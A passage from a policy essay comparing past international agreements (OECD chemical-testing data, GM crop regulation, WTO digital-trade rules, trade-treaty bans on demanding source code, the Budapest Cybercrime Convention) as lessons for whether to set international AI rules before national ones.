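The 1981 decision required members to accept data from laboratories that followed GLP, but it did not create a common way to check that they did. The Council addressed this in 1989 by requiring members to set up authorities to inspect laboratories and audit studies. It also limited the duty to accept data to studies from countries that had done so.

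Members then began to check each other's inspectors. OECD's *International Regulatory Co‑operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety* describes how teams from other countries visit each national inspection programme every ten years and report to a joint working party. A country now has to accept another country's data only if that country's programme has passed and covers the type of product tested, such as cosmetics.

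Since 1997, countries outside the OECD have been able to join the system in two steps. A provisional member must accept everyone else's data while it builds an inspection programme, but nobody has to accept its data until the programme passes an evaluation. The country then becomes a full member with the same rights as an OECD country. According to the OECD, Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand have reached this stage. Their laboratories can sell testing services to companies that need results accepted throughout the system, which gives their governments a reason to accept the one-sided terms of provisional membership.

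MAD has slowly become stricter and wider. It took eight years to add inspections and another eight to open the system to others, while the ozone treaties replaced their main targets in less than three. There was less pressure to change MAD, because weak checking of laboratories does not produce anything as alarming as an ozone hole.

Enforcement is light. Companies can tell the OECD's staff when a country rejects a valid study, and governments discuss the complaint. Governments comply mainly because one that refuses foreign studies risks having its own companies' studies refused abroad, so a heavy penalty is unnecessary, as in the matching game from the first section.

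China is now the biggest chemical producer, but it is neither an OECD member nor a full member of the MAD system. The OECD warns that it may become less representative and influential as production moves to non-member countries.

### Agreeing on tests but not on decisions

MAD sets out how to test a chemical, but each government decides whether companies must test at all and what to do about the results. In 1980 the OECD also tried to settle whether companies must test. Its members backed a minimum set of data, close to the European base set, that companies would have to produce for every new chemical. In the last days of the Carter administration, the EPA proposed a testing policy based on the same set.

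A draft binding decision followed in March 1981. Von Marschall compared it with existing law and found that the Community would need only small changes, while the United States would probably have to amend TSCA, which does not let the EPA order tests on chemicals merely because they are new. By then Ronald Reagan was president. *Creating Regulatory Harmony*, a history of the talks, finds that American industry associations lobbied his new administration to block the agreement, and that their influence was decisive because the administration was sympathetic to their views.

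The United States could have abstained, since OECD decisions do not bind members that abstain. But that risked isolating it, so it pressed for a looser text that everyone could adopt. In December 1982 the Council decided only that "sufficient information" on new chemicals should be available before they went on sale. It made the minimum data set a recommendation, saying the set "can serve as a basis" for a first assessment. Von Marschall, writing while the looser wording was still a proposal, thought it too vague to harmonise anything. He also argued that American law did not require such weak wording, because TSCA did not stop the EPA from using a standard set of tests on the chemicals it investigated.

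The same governments made these two decisions nineteen months apart. They wrote a precise and binding rule when no national law stood in the way, and a vague one when the proposal conflicted with a law that one of the largest producers already had. This supports Erdélyi and Goldsmith's warning that national policies become hard to undo, and it counts against the view that mature domestic law makes agreement easier. But the law was only part of the obstacle. The EPA had once believed that it could require basic testing without amending TSCA, and an administration that wanted the agreement might have asked Congress to amend it.

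The failure also limited what MAD could achieve, because countries can share only data that exist. According to Creager, American companies' notices for new chemicals usually lacked toxicity results, and the EPA ordered tests on only about 200 existing chemicals between 1976 and 2009.

Governments have kept even more freedom over bans and restrictions. They can look at the same evidence and reach different decisions, as they did on asbestos. An American court struck down most of the EPA's ban in 1991, and the EU later prohibited nearly all uses. More than 25 years ago, an OECD task force considered having members also accept each other's approvals of new chemicals. The American environmental group EDF still opposes the idea, arguing that the EPA must judge how people will make and use a chemical in the United States. A factory that releases a substance into a river creates a different risk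 from one that recycles it, even if the toxicity results are identical. For this reason, countries can accept each other's test results more easily than each other's approvals. Government AI institutes that test models jointly have the same choice between sharing results and sharing verdicts.

The split between tests and decisions probably explains much of MAD's early success. No government had to accept a foreign judgement about how much risk its people should bear, or change its list of banned substances. This split also helped the agreement last, because it could stay in place while national laws diverged and ruling parties changed.

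Industry support is a rival explanation. Chemical companies gained from MAD and expected to lose from compulsory testing, and they got what they wanted both times. Countries could also agree to restrict or ban chemicals. In 1973 the OECD's members agreed to restrict polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), toxic oils used in electrical equipment, and the ozone treaties later eliminated whole families of chemicals. Those agreements covered particular substances with evidence of harm. Deciding jointly on every new chemical would have been a much larger task, so a shared testing method was a more practical starting point.

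### New methods and university studies

A shared test method is useful because everyone uses the same one, but this also makes it slow to change. Companies can't rely on other countries accepting a new test until OECD members have agreed on it. For example, before the OECD issued guidance on computer models that predict toxicity, regulators generally used such predictions only in the country that had produced them. A company selling in several countries had good reason to keep using an older animal test even if a faster method was available. The OECD acknowledges that consensus may take longer to reach as the science gets more complex and more countries take part.

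The guidelines do change, however. The OECD published around 45 new ones and updated or corrected 51 others in roughly the decade after 2008, and ICAPO (2025), a coalition of animal protection groups that takes part in the work, reports that 56 updates were announced on a single day in June 2025. These counts don't measure how long a new method waits for approval, but they do rule out the strongest version of the lock-in argument, that shared guidelines can't change once adopted.

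The other complaint is that the system gives too much weight to GLP studies, most of which companies pay for, and too little to university research. Academic laboratories seldom follow GLP because the inspections, archives and quality assurance staff cost too much for a small research group. In the late 2000s, John Peterson Myers, Frederick vom Saal and other scientists objected that regulators assessing bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, had relied on a few industry-funded GLP studies that found no harm at low doses and had given little weight to many academic studies that did. They argued that GLP shows a laboratory kept proper records, but that a well-documented study can still use a method too insensitive to detect the effect.

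MAD requires regulators to accept qualifying studies but leaves them free to consider others. The exclusion of such research therefore comes from national practice, which can change without a new agreement. In November 2026 EconoTimes' *MHRA May Review Non-OECD Non-Clinical Data in Individual Trial Applications* reported that Britain's medicines regulator may consider safety studies from outside the OECD framework in specific cases, although it still expects OECD-standard data as the basis of an application.

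## Genetically modified crops in Europe and the United States

The OECD tried something similar for genetic engineering in the 1980s, with much less success. Companies were moving single genes from one species into another to develop genetically modified (GM) crops that could survive weedkillers or make their own insecticide. The OECD's members agreed on common safety principles before anyone was selling such a crop. Within four years, the United States and the European Community had nevertheless settled on opposite kinds of regulation, and no negotiation or lawsuit since has reconciled them.

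### Common principles, opposite laws

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council*, adopted on 16 July 1986, aimed to give members a common understanding of the safety questions as a basis for further steps. It advised developers to take a new crop from the laboratory to the greenhouse, then to small field trials, and only then to large ones. The report behind it found "no scientific basis for specific legislation" on genetically modified organisms, according to the Belgian Biosafety Server's *Biosafety worldwide*. The advice was not binding, and governments could follow it under almost any law.

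Three weeks earlier, the White House had published the American approach, the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986). It set out how federal agencies would review GM products, mostly under existing laws. Regulators were to judge a product by its characteristics, not by the method that produced it. For example, the EPA reviews the insecticide inside an insect-resistant corn plant much as it reviews other pesticides. Fogleman (1987), in *Regulating Science*, objected that these laws dealt with finished products and fitted research badly. The government also had a commercial motive. In its announcement (Reagan Library, 1986), it described the United States as the world leader in biotechnology and said it expected the field to become a major industry.

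The European Community regulated GM organisms based on how they were made, whatever their new traits. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990) required official consent before anyone released one into the environment. The Council justified this with the principle of preventive action. A company applied in one member country, and if that country's authority approved the product, it notified the other members. If any of them objected, the decision moved to Community level.

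A breeder can make corn tolerate a weedkiller by exposing seeds to radiation and selecting the survivors with the right mutation, and a laboratory can produce the same tolerance by inserting a gene. In principle, American regulators ask the same questions about both plants. In Europe, the Directive exempted the older mutation methods, so only the plant with the inserted gene needed consent.

Both systems were in force before farmers began planting GM crops on a large scale in the mid-1990s. By the time the two governments had a serious trade problem to negotiate over, each had working rules, trained officials and companies used to dealing with them.

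### Europe's halt on approvals

By 1998, the EU had approved 18 GM organisms for commercial release under the Directive, including a soybean that survives the weedkiller Roundup, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005), which advises the US Congress. Approvals then almost stopped, although no law had ended them. A group of member governments said they would not carry out the approval rules until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM products. By January 2004, 22 products were waiting for approval.

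American corn growers lost the most. US grain handlers mix GM and conventional corn because American regulators treat approved GM varieties as equivalent to ordinary ones. Any cargo was therefore likely to contain a variety the EU had not approved, and a few such varieties could shut out the whole American crop. The Congressional Research Service's *Agricultural Biotechnology* (2010) puts US corn exports to the EU at about $300 million a year in the three years before the halt, and at less than a tenth of that during it.

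CBS News reported a smaller drop, from $63 million in 1998 to $12.5 million in 2002, and listed falling prices and recession among other possible causes. The lower starting figure probably reflects delays in approving American varieties, which had already cut sales by 1998. Soybeans, a much bigger American export to Europe, were not blocked because the only GM variety American farmers then grew commercially already had EU approval.

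Europe had bought only about 4% of America's corn exports, so the direct loss was modest. American farm groups also worried that the halt would make other countries doubt the safety of American crops.

### The Cartagena Protocol

During the halt, governments negotiated the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty on trade in GM organisms. It is a protocol to the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, so it follows the framework model that worked for ozone. Governments adopted it on 29 January 2000, and it entered into force on 11 September 2003, after 50 ratifications (Biosafety Clearing-House, *Parties to the Cartagena Protocol and its Supplementary Protocol*). By then, the EU and the United States had conflicting domestic rules in force.

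The Protocol requires an importing country's informed consent before the first shipment of GM seed for planting. The rules for grain meant for food, feed or processing are lighter. Countries post their decisions in a shared database, and importers may apply their own approval laws. Importers can also refuse GM organisms as a precaution, and the International Trade Centre's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity* notes that they can do so even without scientific evidence of harm.

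An inspector could easily tell whether seed had arrived without consent. It is much harder to tell when a refusal would breach the Protocol, because the importer needs so little proof to refuse. The negotiators also left open how the Protocol relates to trade law. They declared in the preamble that it changes no rights under existing agreements, and then that it is not subordinate to them.

The treaty has 173 parties, including Brazil, China and India, according to the Biosafety Clearing-House's *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*. But the United States, which had 48% of the world's GM acreage in 2009, never ratified the parent convention and so cannot join. Canada and Argentina signed the Protocol but did not ratify it. Australia did neither, and the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety Ratification List* (2026) still does not include it. The exporters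 with the most to lose stayed out, and the Protocol lacked the kind of ban on trade with non-parties that helped bring countries into the ozone treaties.

The parties to the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety have added to it only slowly. They adopted a supplementary treaty on liability for damage in 2010, but it did not enter into force until 2018. The main procedure for seed shipments has not changed since 2000.

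### The WTO ruling of 2006

The exporters preferred another forum, the World Trade Organization (WTO), where the United States, Canada and Argentina filed complaints in May 2003. The WTO's agreement on food safety and plant health lets members restrict imports to protect health, but they must justify the restrictions scientifically and complete approval procedures without undue delay.

The EU denied that any moratorium existed, but the panel found a general halt between June 1999 and August 2003, and undue delay for 24 of the 27 products the complainants had named, according to the US Trade Representative's record of the case, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. The panel also faulted import and marketing bans that six member states, including France, Germany and Italy, kept on products the EU had already approved. None of the bans rested on an adequate risk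 assessment. The panel did not take the Cartagena Protocol into account because not every WTO member had joined it.

But the complainants' victory was limited. *From 800 pages to 1* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2006) summarizes the interim ruling and lists what the panel chose not to examine, including whether GM products are safe and whether the EU may require approval before sale. The EU could therefore comply by processing applications faster, without changing its law.

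The EU had restarted approvals in May 2004, more than two years before the WTO's final report, once its new labelling rules applied. These rules require a label on food and animal feed if GM material exceeds 0.9% of an ingredient, even when processing has removed every detectable trace. In a 2009 statement reprinted in Technology Networks' *Canada and European Communities End WTO Dispute on GMOs*, the European Commission cited 21 authorisations as proof that its procedures worked normally. The American biotechnology association BIO (2009) replied that 70 products were awaiting approval, up from 40 a year earlier, because applications were arriving faster than decisions.

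Canada settled in July 2009, after the EU had approved the last of its pending varieties of canola (an oilseed crop). The settlement provided for talks twice a year but did not change EU law. Argentina accepted similar terms in 2010. The United States asked for permission to retaliate in January 2008, then agreed with the EU to suspend the arbitration, and USTR still lists the case as pending. A new problem had begun in 2007, when the EU started blocking American exports of corn gluten, an animal feed, because it accepted no trace of unapproved corn in the shipments.

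EU imports of GM crops recovered more than cultivation did. Between the start of 1999 and the spring of 2010, the EU approved only one new GM crop for cultivation, a starch potato. In 2009, American farmers planted GM varieties on 91% of their soybean acres, 88% of their cotton acres and 85% of their corn acres. In 2015 the EU gave member states a legal right to ban cultivation of approved crops for reasons other than safety, such as land use, so they no longer needed a risk assessment to justify a ban.

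### Entrenched rules or different publics?

The best-known explanation for this comes from the political scientist Mark Pollack and the legal scholar Gregory Shaffer. *When Cooperation Fails* (2009) argues that the two regulatory systems became politicised and entrenched, and that this shaped every later negotiation. Pollack and Shaffer set out the steps in *The Interaction of International and Domestic Law* (2010), on the international law blog Opinio Juris.

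The split between Europe and the United States over genetically modified crops was probably not inevitable. Interest groups on each side made use of existing differences in culture and institutions, and chance events contributed, especially Europe's food scandals of the 1990s. Once the two regulatory systems were in place, they became hard to change. Officials met to look for the best policy together but made no progress, because any common rule would have required one side to do most of the adapting. Each side then took its own rules to the forum most likely to accept them. The Americans went to the WTO and the Europeans to the biodiversity convention, which left international law with two sets of rules that favored different policies.

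This fits the account of switching costs in the first section's matching game, except that the states in that game don't mind which standard they share. Europe and the United States each thought their own standard was right, so paying one side to switch would not have solved much.

The obvious objection is that Europeans and Americans wanted different things, so their governments would have clashed over GM food even if they had signed a treaty first. The US Department of Agriculture found that European consumers had vocally opposed GM food while American consumers had raised few objections. British authorities had insisted that people could not catch mad cow disease from beef, but evidence that they could had emerged by 1996. In 1999, inspectors found high levels of dioxin in Belgian meat and eggs. Neither scandal involved GM crops, but both damaged trust in the officials who would approve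 them. Farm interests also differed, because American growers had planted GM crops widely and wanted to export the harvest.

The order of events partly supports this objection. The Directive came six years before the link between mad cow disease and human illness became clear, and the EU approved 18 products under it, so the law alone did not cause the halt. European politics changed in the late 1990s, and if Europe had agreed in 1986 to follow the American approach, that agreement might well have collapsed under the same pressure.

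Public opinion can't easily explain the form the conflict took, though. The Directive had given each member government a say over each crop, so a minority of governments could turn voters' distrust into a general halt without passing a law. In the American system, elected politicians did not vote on individual varieties. European interests were also divided. Feed importers complained about shortages and high prices and wanted looser rules on traces of unapproved crops, but the rules stayed. I think the law made the quarrel easier to start and much harder to end, but this evidence doesn't establish that it caused the quarrel.

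Even so, the two sides avoided a trade war. In *Who Decides and Why?* (Opinio Juris, 2010), a reviewer of the book credits international institutions with channelling the dispute and so far preventing one. Pollack and Shaffer also saw some change in the United States by 2010. Regulators had increased the trials they required for many GM seeds, and farmers hesitated to plant new varieties that Europe and other large markets might reject.

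### Gene editing and the law of 2026

Gene editing is a useful test of how long the divergence lasts, because it arrived after both systems had matured. Tools such as CRISPR, first described in 2012, can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point without leaving genes from another species in it. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants made with the new methods fell under the EU's main law on GM organisms, which dated from 2001. A plant with a small edit that might also have arisen in nature therefore needed the same approval as one carrying a gene from a bacterium.

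Changing this took most of a decade. EU governments asked for a study in 2019, the European Commission published it in 2021 and proposed a new law in 2023, and the European Parliament gave final approval on 17 June 2026. The new regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, ten years after the court's ruling. Until then, the old rules still cover edited plants.

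The regulation divides the plants into two categories, according to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials verify this, the plants are exempt from most GM rules, but seed bags must be labelled and organic farmers may not use the plants. Category 2 covers plants with larger changes, which still require risk assessment, authorisation and labelling.

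For category 1 plants, Europe has moved towards the American idea of judging the plant rather than the method. The move is narrow, because category 1 excludes plants edited to tolerate herbicides or to produce known insecticides, the two main traits for which American farmers buy GM seed. Crops containing genes from unrelated species stay under the old system. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) reports that the EU still has no route for edited farm animals or microorganisms.

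European farm organisations welcomed the change, which suggests that farm interests in Europe did not always oppose the technology. But six national governments voted against the regulation, including Austria and Hungary, and three abstained, including Germany, according to the minutes of the Council of the EU.

In September 2026, Slovakia asked the Court of Justice to review the regulation, and a group led by the German organic plant breeders Dottenfelder Bio-Saat sued in the EU's General Court (GMWatch, *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*). SAFE (2026), a consumer group that supports the Slovak case, argues that dropping labels and tracing threatens organic production. Organic breeders and food companies, which built their businesses around the old rules, are now among those defending them in court.

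## Digital trade rules written before AI law

Europe and the United States were defending existing laws when they clashed over GM crops. In digital trade, governments began agreeing to limits on how they treat software in 1998, years before any of them had a general law on AI. One commitment bars customs duties on electronic transmissions. Another bars governments from demanding a foreign company's source code, the instructions that programmers write, before the company may sell its program.

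### A temporary promise that lasted 28 years

In May 1998, WTO ministers in Geneva declared that members would "continue their current practice of not imposing customs duties on electronic transmissions". No member charged such duties, so none had to change its policy. Importing countries were still uneasy, according to ISID (2026), an Indian research institute, because a product subject to duty in one form should normally be subject to it in another. Importers paid duty on a film on videocassette but not on the same film sent down a telephone line. Members thought the trade was too new to settle the matter, so they agreed on a temporary moratorium.

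It was soft law. Ministers adopted it outside the WTO's main agreements, so no member could bring a case over a breach (Jose, 2026, *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*). They also had to renew it, usually at their conferences about every two years. It lapsed in 1999 and 2003, when conferences failed over other subjects, and members revived it both times.

Ministers never defined "electronic transmissions". Some developing countries held that the moratorium covered only the signal, so a government could still tax the film it carried. The United States, Japan and others replied that nearly all the value is in the film, and that a ban on taxing the signal alone would be almost meaningless. On their reading, the moratorium covered anything sent over a network, which would include a subscription to a foreign AI model. Indonesia took the narrow view and in 2018 created a tariff line for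 software and other digital goods, but set the rate at zero.

The disagreement mattered more as trade moved online. In 2019 Rashmi Banga, an economist at the UN's trade and development body, estimated that the moratorium could be costing developing countries about $10 billion a year in tariffs. The OECD put the average loss in 2023 at 0.68% of customs revenue, or about 0.1% of all government revenue. The European Centre for International Political Economy, a free-trade think tank in Brussels, calculated that if India imposed duties, it would lose 49 times more in economic output than it would collect.

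Much of the gap between the estimates comes from their assumptions. Suppose people in one country spend $1 billion a year on foreign films, games and software online. The country has promised the WTO never to charge more than 30% on such goods, but it usually charges 8%. The lost revenue is $300 million at 30% and $80 million at 8%. If half the imports come from partners with free-trade agreements, the $80 million falls to $40 million, and it falls further if the duty makes people buy less. An economist can defend any of these figures. Developing countries that want the duties also have a reason the estimates leave out: to give local software firms some protection while they grow.

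### What ministers decided at Yaoundé

In 2022, India, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Sri Lanka threatened to block renewal of the moratorium, and the compromise gave it an end date for the first time. The next decision, in 2024, was stricter. The moratorium would expire at the following conference or on 31 March 2026, whichever came first, and the text included no reference to renewal. Opponents no longer had to persuade other members, because the moratorium would end unless all 166 agreed to keep it.

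Ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 March 2026. The United States and its co-sponsors wanted a permanent moratorium that covered content as well as the signal, while India and South Africa had wanted it to expire. Both sides compromised. The United States reduced its request to an extension until the end of 2030, but Brazil insisted on a two-year extension. In *WTO General Council Meeting Statements* (2026), the American ambassador, Barloon, says 164 members supported the compromise and two did not. USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) identifies the two as Brazil and Turkey.

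The ministers adopted decisions on fisheries subsidies, small economies and the treatment of developing countries under product-safety rules, but none on the moratorium. Near midnight on 29 March, Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala told delegates that they had run out of time and that the draft was "still missing some important numbers" (*MC14 Reactions*, 2026). The draft went to the WTO's General Council in Geneva, and the moratorium lapsed at the end of the month.

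Turkey dropped its objection in May, leaving Brazil as the only objector. Geneva Watch's *MC14 Decisions Postponed to July GC Meeting* (2026) reports that Brazil was willing to reconsider if others negotiated seriously on agriculture. In October, Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reported that the moratorium was still lapsed.

Smaller groups have filled part of the gap. The United States and 18 other members pledged not to charge one another duties from 8 May, and the group had grown to 23 by the end of the month. The EU, Britain, Canada and Switzerland did not join at the launch. A separate Agreement on Electronic Commerce has 67 participants and its own ban on duties, but the United States is not among them. Because other members have blocked the agreement from becoming part of WTO law, its participants plan to apply it through interim arrangements. At the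 July meeting, the United States insisted that the agreement is not a WTO agreement, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). In October, the United States also objected to Okonjo-Iweala holding the ratification papers, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

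The moratorium is mixed evidence for early agreement. Every producer of digital goods belonged to it, and no member charged a duty in 28 years. But Jose thinks this was due more to practical difficulty than to the promise, since customs officers would have to decide what a download is worth, where it came from and when it arrived. The text was vague from the start, and members discussed its scope for years without narrowing it. The smaller pacts are clearer, and each covers both signal and content, but they achieved this by leaving out the governments that disagreed.

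The Montreal Protocol had the opposite default, because its cuts stood unless a large majority voted to stop them. Brazil would have gained nothing under those rules by using its veto to raise the issue of farm trade.

### The ban on demanding source code

Some governments have made foreign companies hand over source code before selling in their markets. American trade officials treated this as part of a wider problem of forced technology transfer in China, according to Brookings' *United States International Trade Commission Fact Finding Investigation*. A company that shows its code to a ministry may find a local competitor using it, and a published list of flaws would help hackers. Bans on forced disclosure therefore started as protection for trade secrets, and their drafters were thinking mainly of ordinary software.

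Eleven countries signed the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) in March 2018. Its source-code article came almost unchanged from an earlier trans-Pacific deal that the United States had negotiated and then abandoned. The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), signed that November and in force since July 2020, has a wider ban on requiring companies to disclose source code. The negotiators of both treaties had no AI law to take into account. The European Commission did not propose the AI Act until 2021.

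| | CPTPP, Article 14.17 | USMCA, Article 19.16 |
|---|---|---|
| What a government may not demand | Source code | Source code, and any algorithm expressed in it |
| Software covered | Mass-market software | All software |
| Critical infrastructure | Left out of the ban | No special rule |
| Exception for regulators and courts | None for access; a government may order changes to code so that it complies with the law | Access for a specific investigation or similar proceeding |

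Both bans apply when a government makes access a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software, and they protect only software owned by a person or company from another member country. The USMCA defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". Read literally, that covers much of what an AI regulator might ask about.

The USMCA's exception, in the article's second paragraph, allows a regulator or court to require a company to preserve source code or an algorithm and make it available for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". The regulator must protect the code or algorithm from unauthorised disclosure.

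### A regulator that wants to look before release

Suppose Canada set up an AI regulator with the power to examine every frontier model before anyone in Canada could use it. If a California company wanted to release a model there, whether the treaty allowed the examination would depend on what the regulator asked for.

The article does not apply when officials send the model prompts and study its answers, because the company hands over no source code. They could, for example, spend weeks trying to make the model help with a cyberattack. They could also demand the company's own test results, unless those described the algorithm in enough detail to amount to disclosing it.

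If officials want the code that trained the model, the ban applies directly, because the code belongs to an American company and handing it over is a condition for using the model in Canada. It is less clear whether the ban covers the model's weights, the billions of numbers that it learns in training and that determine most of what it does. No programmer wrote them, so they are probably not source code. But a company could argue that the weights are part of the steps by which the program obtains its results, and that taking them means taking the algorithm. The treaty does not address this, and no trade panel is known to have ruled on it.

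The regulator would then invoke the exception, and the two sides would argue over the word "specific". The company would read it as a particular case, opened for a reason. It would argue that if a standing order to submit every model counts as a specific examination, any government could escape the ban by calling its market-entry requirement an examination. The regulator would answer that it is examining one named model at a time, and that "inspection" and "examination" are words for routine work, since bank examiners and food inspectors do not wait for a suspicion.

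I find the company's reading somewhat stronger when a rule requires everyone to submit code in advance, and the regulator's stronger when a rule lets officials choose which models to inspect. The EU belongs to neither treaty, but its AI Act takes the second approach, letting officials request source code when they evaluate a particular model. A Canadian law written that way would probably survive a treaty challenge.

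Canada would have two more defences. The treaty permits measures necessary to protect life or health, although the United States could reply that access to the code is unnecessary because testing the model through prompts would be enough. The treaty's security exception also gives each government wide discretion. The digital trade chapter does not cover government purchasing, so a ministry that buys a model can write access to the code into the contract.

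The treaty would not help a Canadian or Chinese developer resist the same demand, and it does not limit what Washington may ask of American companies. It therefore mainly constrains Canada and Mexico, which import most of their frontier AI. The difference is greater in the CPTPP. The United States is not a member, so the agreement's clause does not protect software that the leading American developers own at home.

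### Does the exception suffice?

Public Citizen, an American consumer group, contends that locking a deregulatory agenda into enforceable trade agreements would be disastrous for the regulation of technology companies worldwide. A narrower 2021 study by Kristina Irion, a law scholar at the University of Amsterdam, written for German consumer groups, found that source-code clauses could hinder outside audits of AI systems. The exception in the USMCA's source-code clause mentions regulatory bodies and judicial authorities but not private auditors. A law that sent code to private auditors, as some AI proposals would, would therefore have to rely on a regulator to pass it on.

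Industry groups reply that the exception already gives governments what they need. *USMCA Supercharging Digital Trade for American Businesses and Workers*, from the Internet Association, a former lobby for internet companies, said the clause protects firms without interfering with specific regulatory needs. *Comments on the Operation of the USMCA*, which the software trade association BSA submitted in November 2025, calls the digital rules a cornerstone of American economic and national security strategy.

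The industry side has the stronger argument about current AI laws. Frontier AI laws passed after the trade rules mostly require companies to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and regulators can learn a lot about a model without reading its code. The critics are more convincing about future laws, because if safety researchers find a way to detect hidden goals in a model by examining its weights, regulators may want routine access to every model's weights, and the text doesn't make clear whether they could require it. The trade rules can also deter regulation without a case reaching a dispute panel. A ministry's lawyers may advise against a clause that could start a trade dispute, and nobody outside the ministry would know.

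Under the trans-Pacific rules, a country can protect future laws by listing measures that the source-code article will not cover, but Public Citizen's *TPP Ecommerce Chapter Analysis* points out that the other parties must agree to each one. A government therefore has to know during the negotiations which laws it will want later. Few governments in 2015 could have described an AI regulator, and this is the strongest evidence in this case for writing national rules first.

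### The American reversal

On 25 October 2023, the United States withdrew its support for three proposals it had championed in the WTO's e-commerce talks, though it stayed in the talks. The proposals would ban demands for source code, protect cross-border data flows and forbid rules that make companies store data locally. The office of Katherine Tai, then the US Trade Representative, explained that many countries were re-examining their approach to data and source code, and that trade rules should leave room for those debates.

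Consumer groups welcomed the decision. Business groups attacked it, and Ron Wyden, then the Democratic chair of the Senate Finance Committee, called it a win for China. Both sides had a point, since Congress had no AI law and could not say what it would need, while the countries that force companies to hand over code were glad to see the proposal lose its main sponsor.

The WTO talks went on without the disputed subjects. The text that most participants accepted in July 2024 has no article on source code. It bans duties on electronic transmissions, with a review after five years, but IISD's *Online Tariffs* notes that the United States, Brazil and Turkey did not sign on. The American retreat in Geneva did not change the USMCA, so for at least the next year the United States was bound in North America by a rule it would no longer propose anywhere else.

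American policy changed again under Donald Trump, whose government has sought digital commitments from trading partners by threatening higher tariffs on their other exports. Jose cites an analysis of deals with nine partners, which covers data flows, digital taxes, duties on transmissions and conditions for entering the market. The agreement with Malaysia, signed in October 2025, barred it from requiring American firms to hand over source code as a condition of doing business there. For a small country, the threat of a tariff over an unwelcome AI law may matter more than whether the wording of an exception permits that law.

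### Changing a rule that nobody has tested

The United States, Mexico and Canada were to review the USMCA in July 2026 and decide whether to extend it for 16 years. Without an extension, they review it annually and it expires in 2036. *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade*, kept by ICPA, an association of trade-compliance professionals, covers the annual negotiations and reports no published American or Mexican proposal to rewrite the whole digital chapter. It lists an AI-specific interpretation or side letter on source code and model weights as one possible change. A one-page letter could settle whether routine examination is "specific", and it would be far easier to agree on than a new treaty.

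So far, the source-code clauses have become broader but no clearer. Between the trans-Pacific text and the USMCA, negotiators added algorithms and an exception for regulators, and removed the limit to mass-market software, before anybody had tried to apply the rule to an AI model. The central terms are precise enough for an inspector to recognise a breach when a government demands ordinary code at the border, but much less precise for a regulator examining a model. The treaties only partly cover the main AI producers, since the United States belongs to one of the two and China to neither.

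These rules do lock governments in, but less than sceptics of early agreement tend to fear. Any USMCA government can leave with six months' notice, although it would give up the rest of the treaty to escape one article. Trans-Pacific governments are also considering additions to their rules, and PECC (2025), a regional policy network, recommends widening the CPTPP's e-commerce chapter to cover AI governance. Members that do this will have to decide whether the chapter's old source-code article needs an exception for the regulators they have since created.

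## The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime

The trade rules on source code limit what governments may do about software. The 2001 Convention on Cybercrime instead obliges governments to pass laws, and most countries had few or none of the required laws when it was adopted.

The Philippines was one of those countries. On 4 May 2000 a computer worm called the Love Bug began spreading through emails with the subject line "ILOVEYOU". When someone opened the attachment, the worm overwrote files and mailed itself to everyone in the victim's address book. It reached millions of computers within days. Investigators traced it to Manila and to Onel de Guzman, a former computing student, but no Philippine law made it a crime to write or release a virus. Prosecutors tried a credit-card fraud statute, found it did not fit, and dropped the case in August. The United States could not extradite de Guzman either,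 because extradition normally requires the act to be a crime in both countries. The Philippines passed a law against hacking and viruses within six weeks of the outbreak, but could not apply it retroactively.

### From recommendations to a treaty

Investigators had known about this problem for years. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime*, a 2022 edition of the treaty, includes recollections from Martha Stansell-Gamm, who helped negotiate it for the US Department of Justice. She recalls that when American investigators in the early 1990s traced a computer break-in to another country and asked for help, officials there often asked, "Is that a crime?" In 1995 she asked a group of detectives from a European capital whether their law allowed them to trace an intrusion. They conferred and replied that they had no idea but would do it anyway.

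Governments began with non-binding guidance. An OECD report in 1986 listed computer abuses that countries should consider making crimes. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that now has 46 member countries and has since written a treaty on AI, recommended a list of offences in 1989 and a set of police powers in 1995. Kenneth Harris, another American negotiator, writes that these recommendations became the basis for most of the Convention's articles. Negotiators began drafting a binding text in April 1997, three years before the Love Bug, so the worm did not prompt the drafting, though it may have made governments keener to finish.

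The Convention opened for signature in Budapest on 23 November 2001 and entered into force on 1 July 2004, after five countries had ratified it. In 2001 some countries had no domestic rules on cybercrime, while the United States and Britain had been prosecuting hackers under their own laws for about a decade. Even in 2013, by the Council of Europe's count, only 70 countries had most of the Convention's offences in their law, and there must have been fewer in 2001. The Convention therefore came early in the development of domestic rules for most of the countries that later used it, and fairly late for those that led the drafting.

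### What the Convention requires

Each party must make nine kinds of conduct a crime under its own law. Five concern attacks on computers: illegal access, illegal interception, damaging data, seriously hindering a system, and making or supplying tools or passwords for any of these. The others are computer-related forgery, computer-related fraud, offences involving child sexual abuse material, and copyright infringement on a commercial scale. Parties have some choice over the details. For example, a party may criminalize access only if the intruder got past a security measure.

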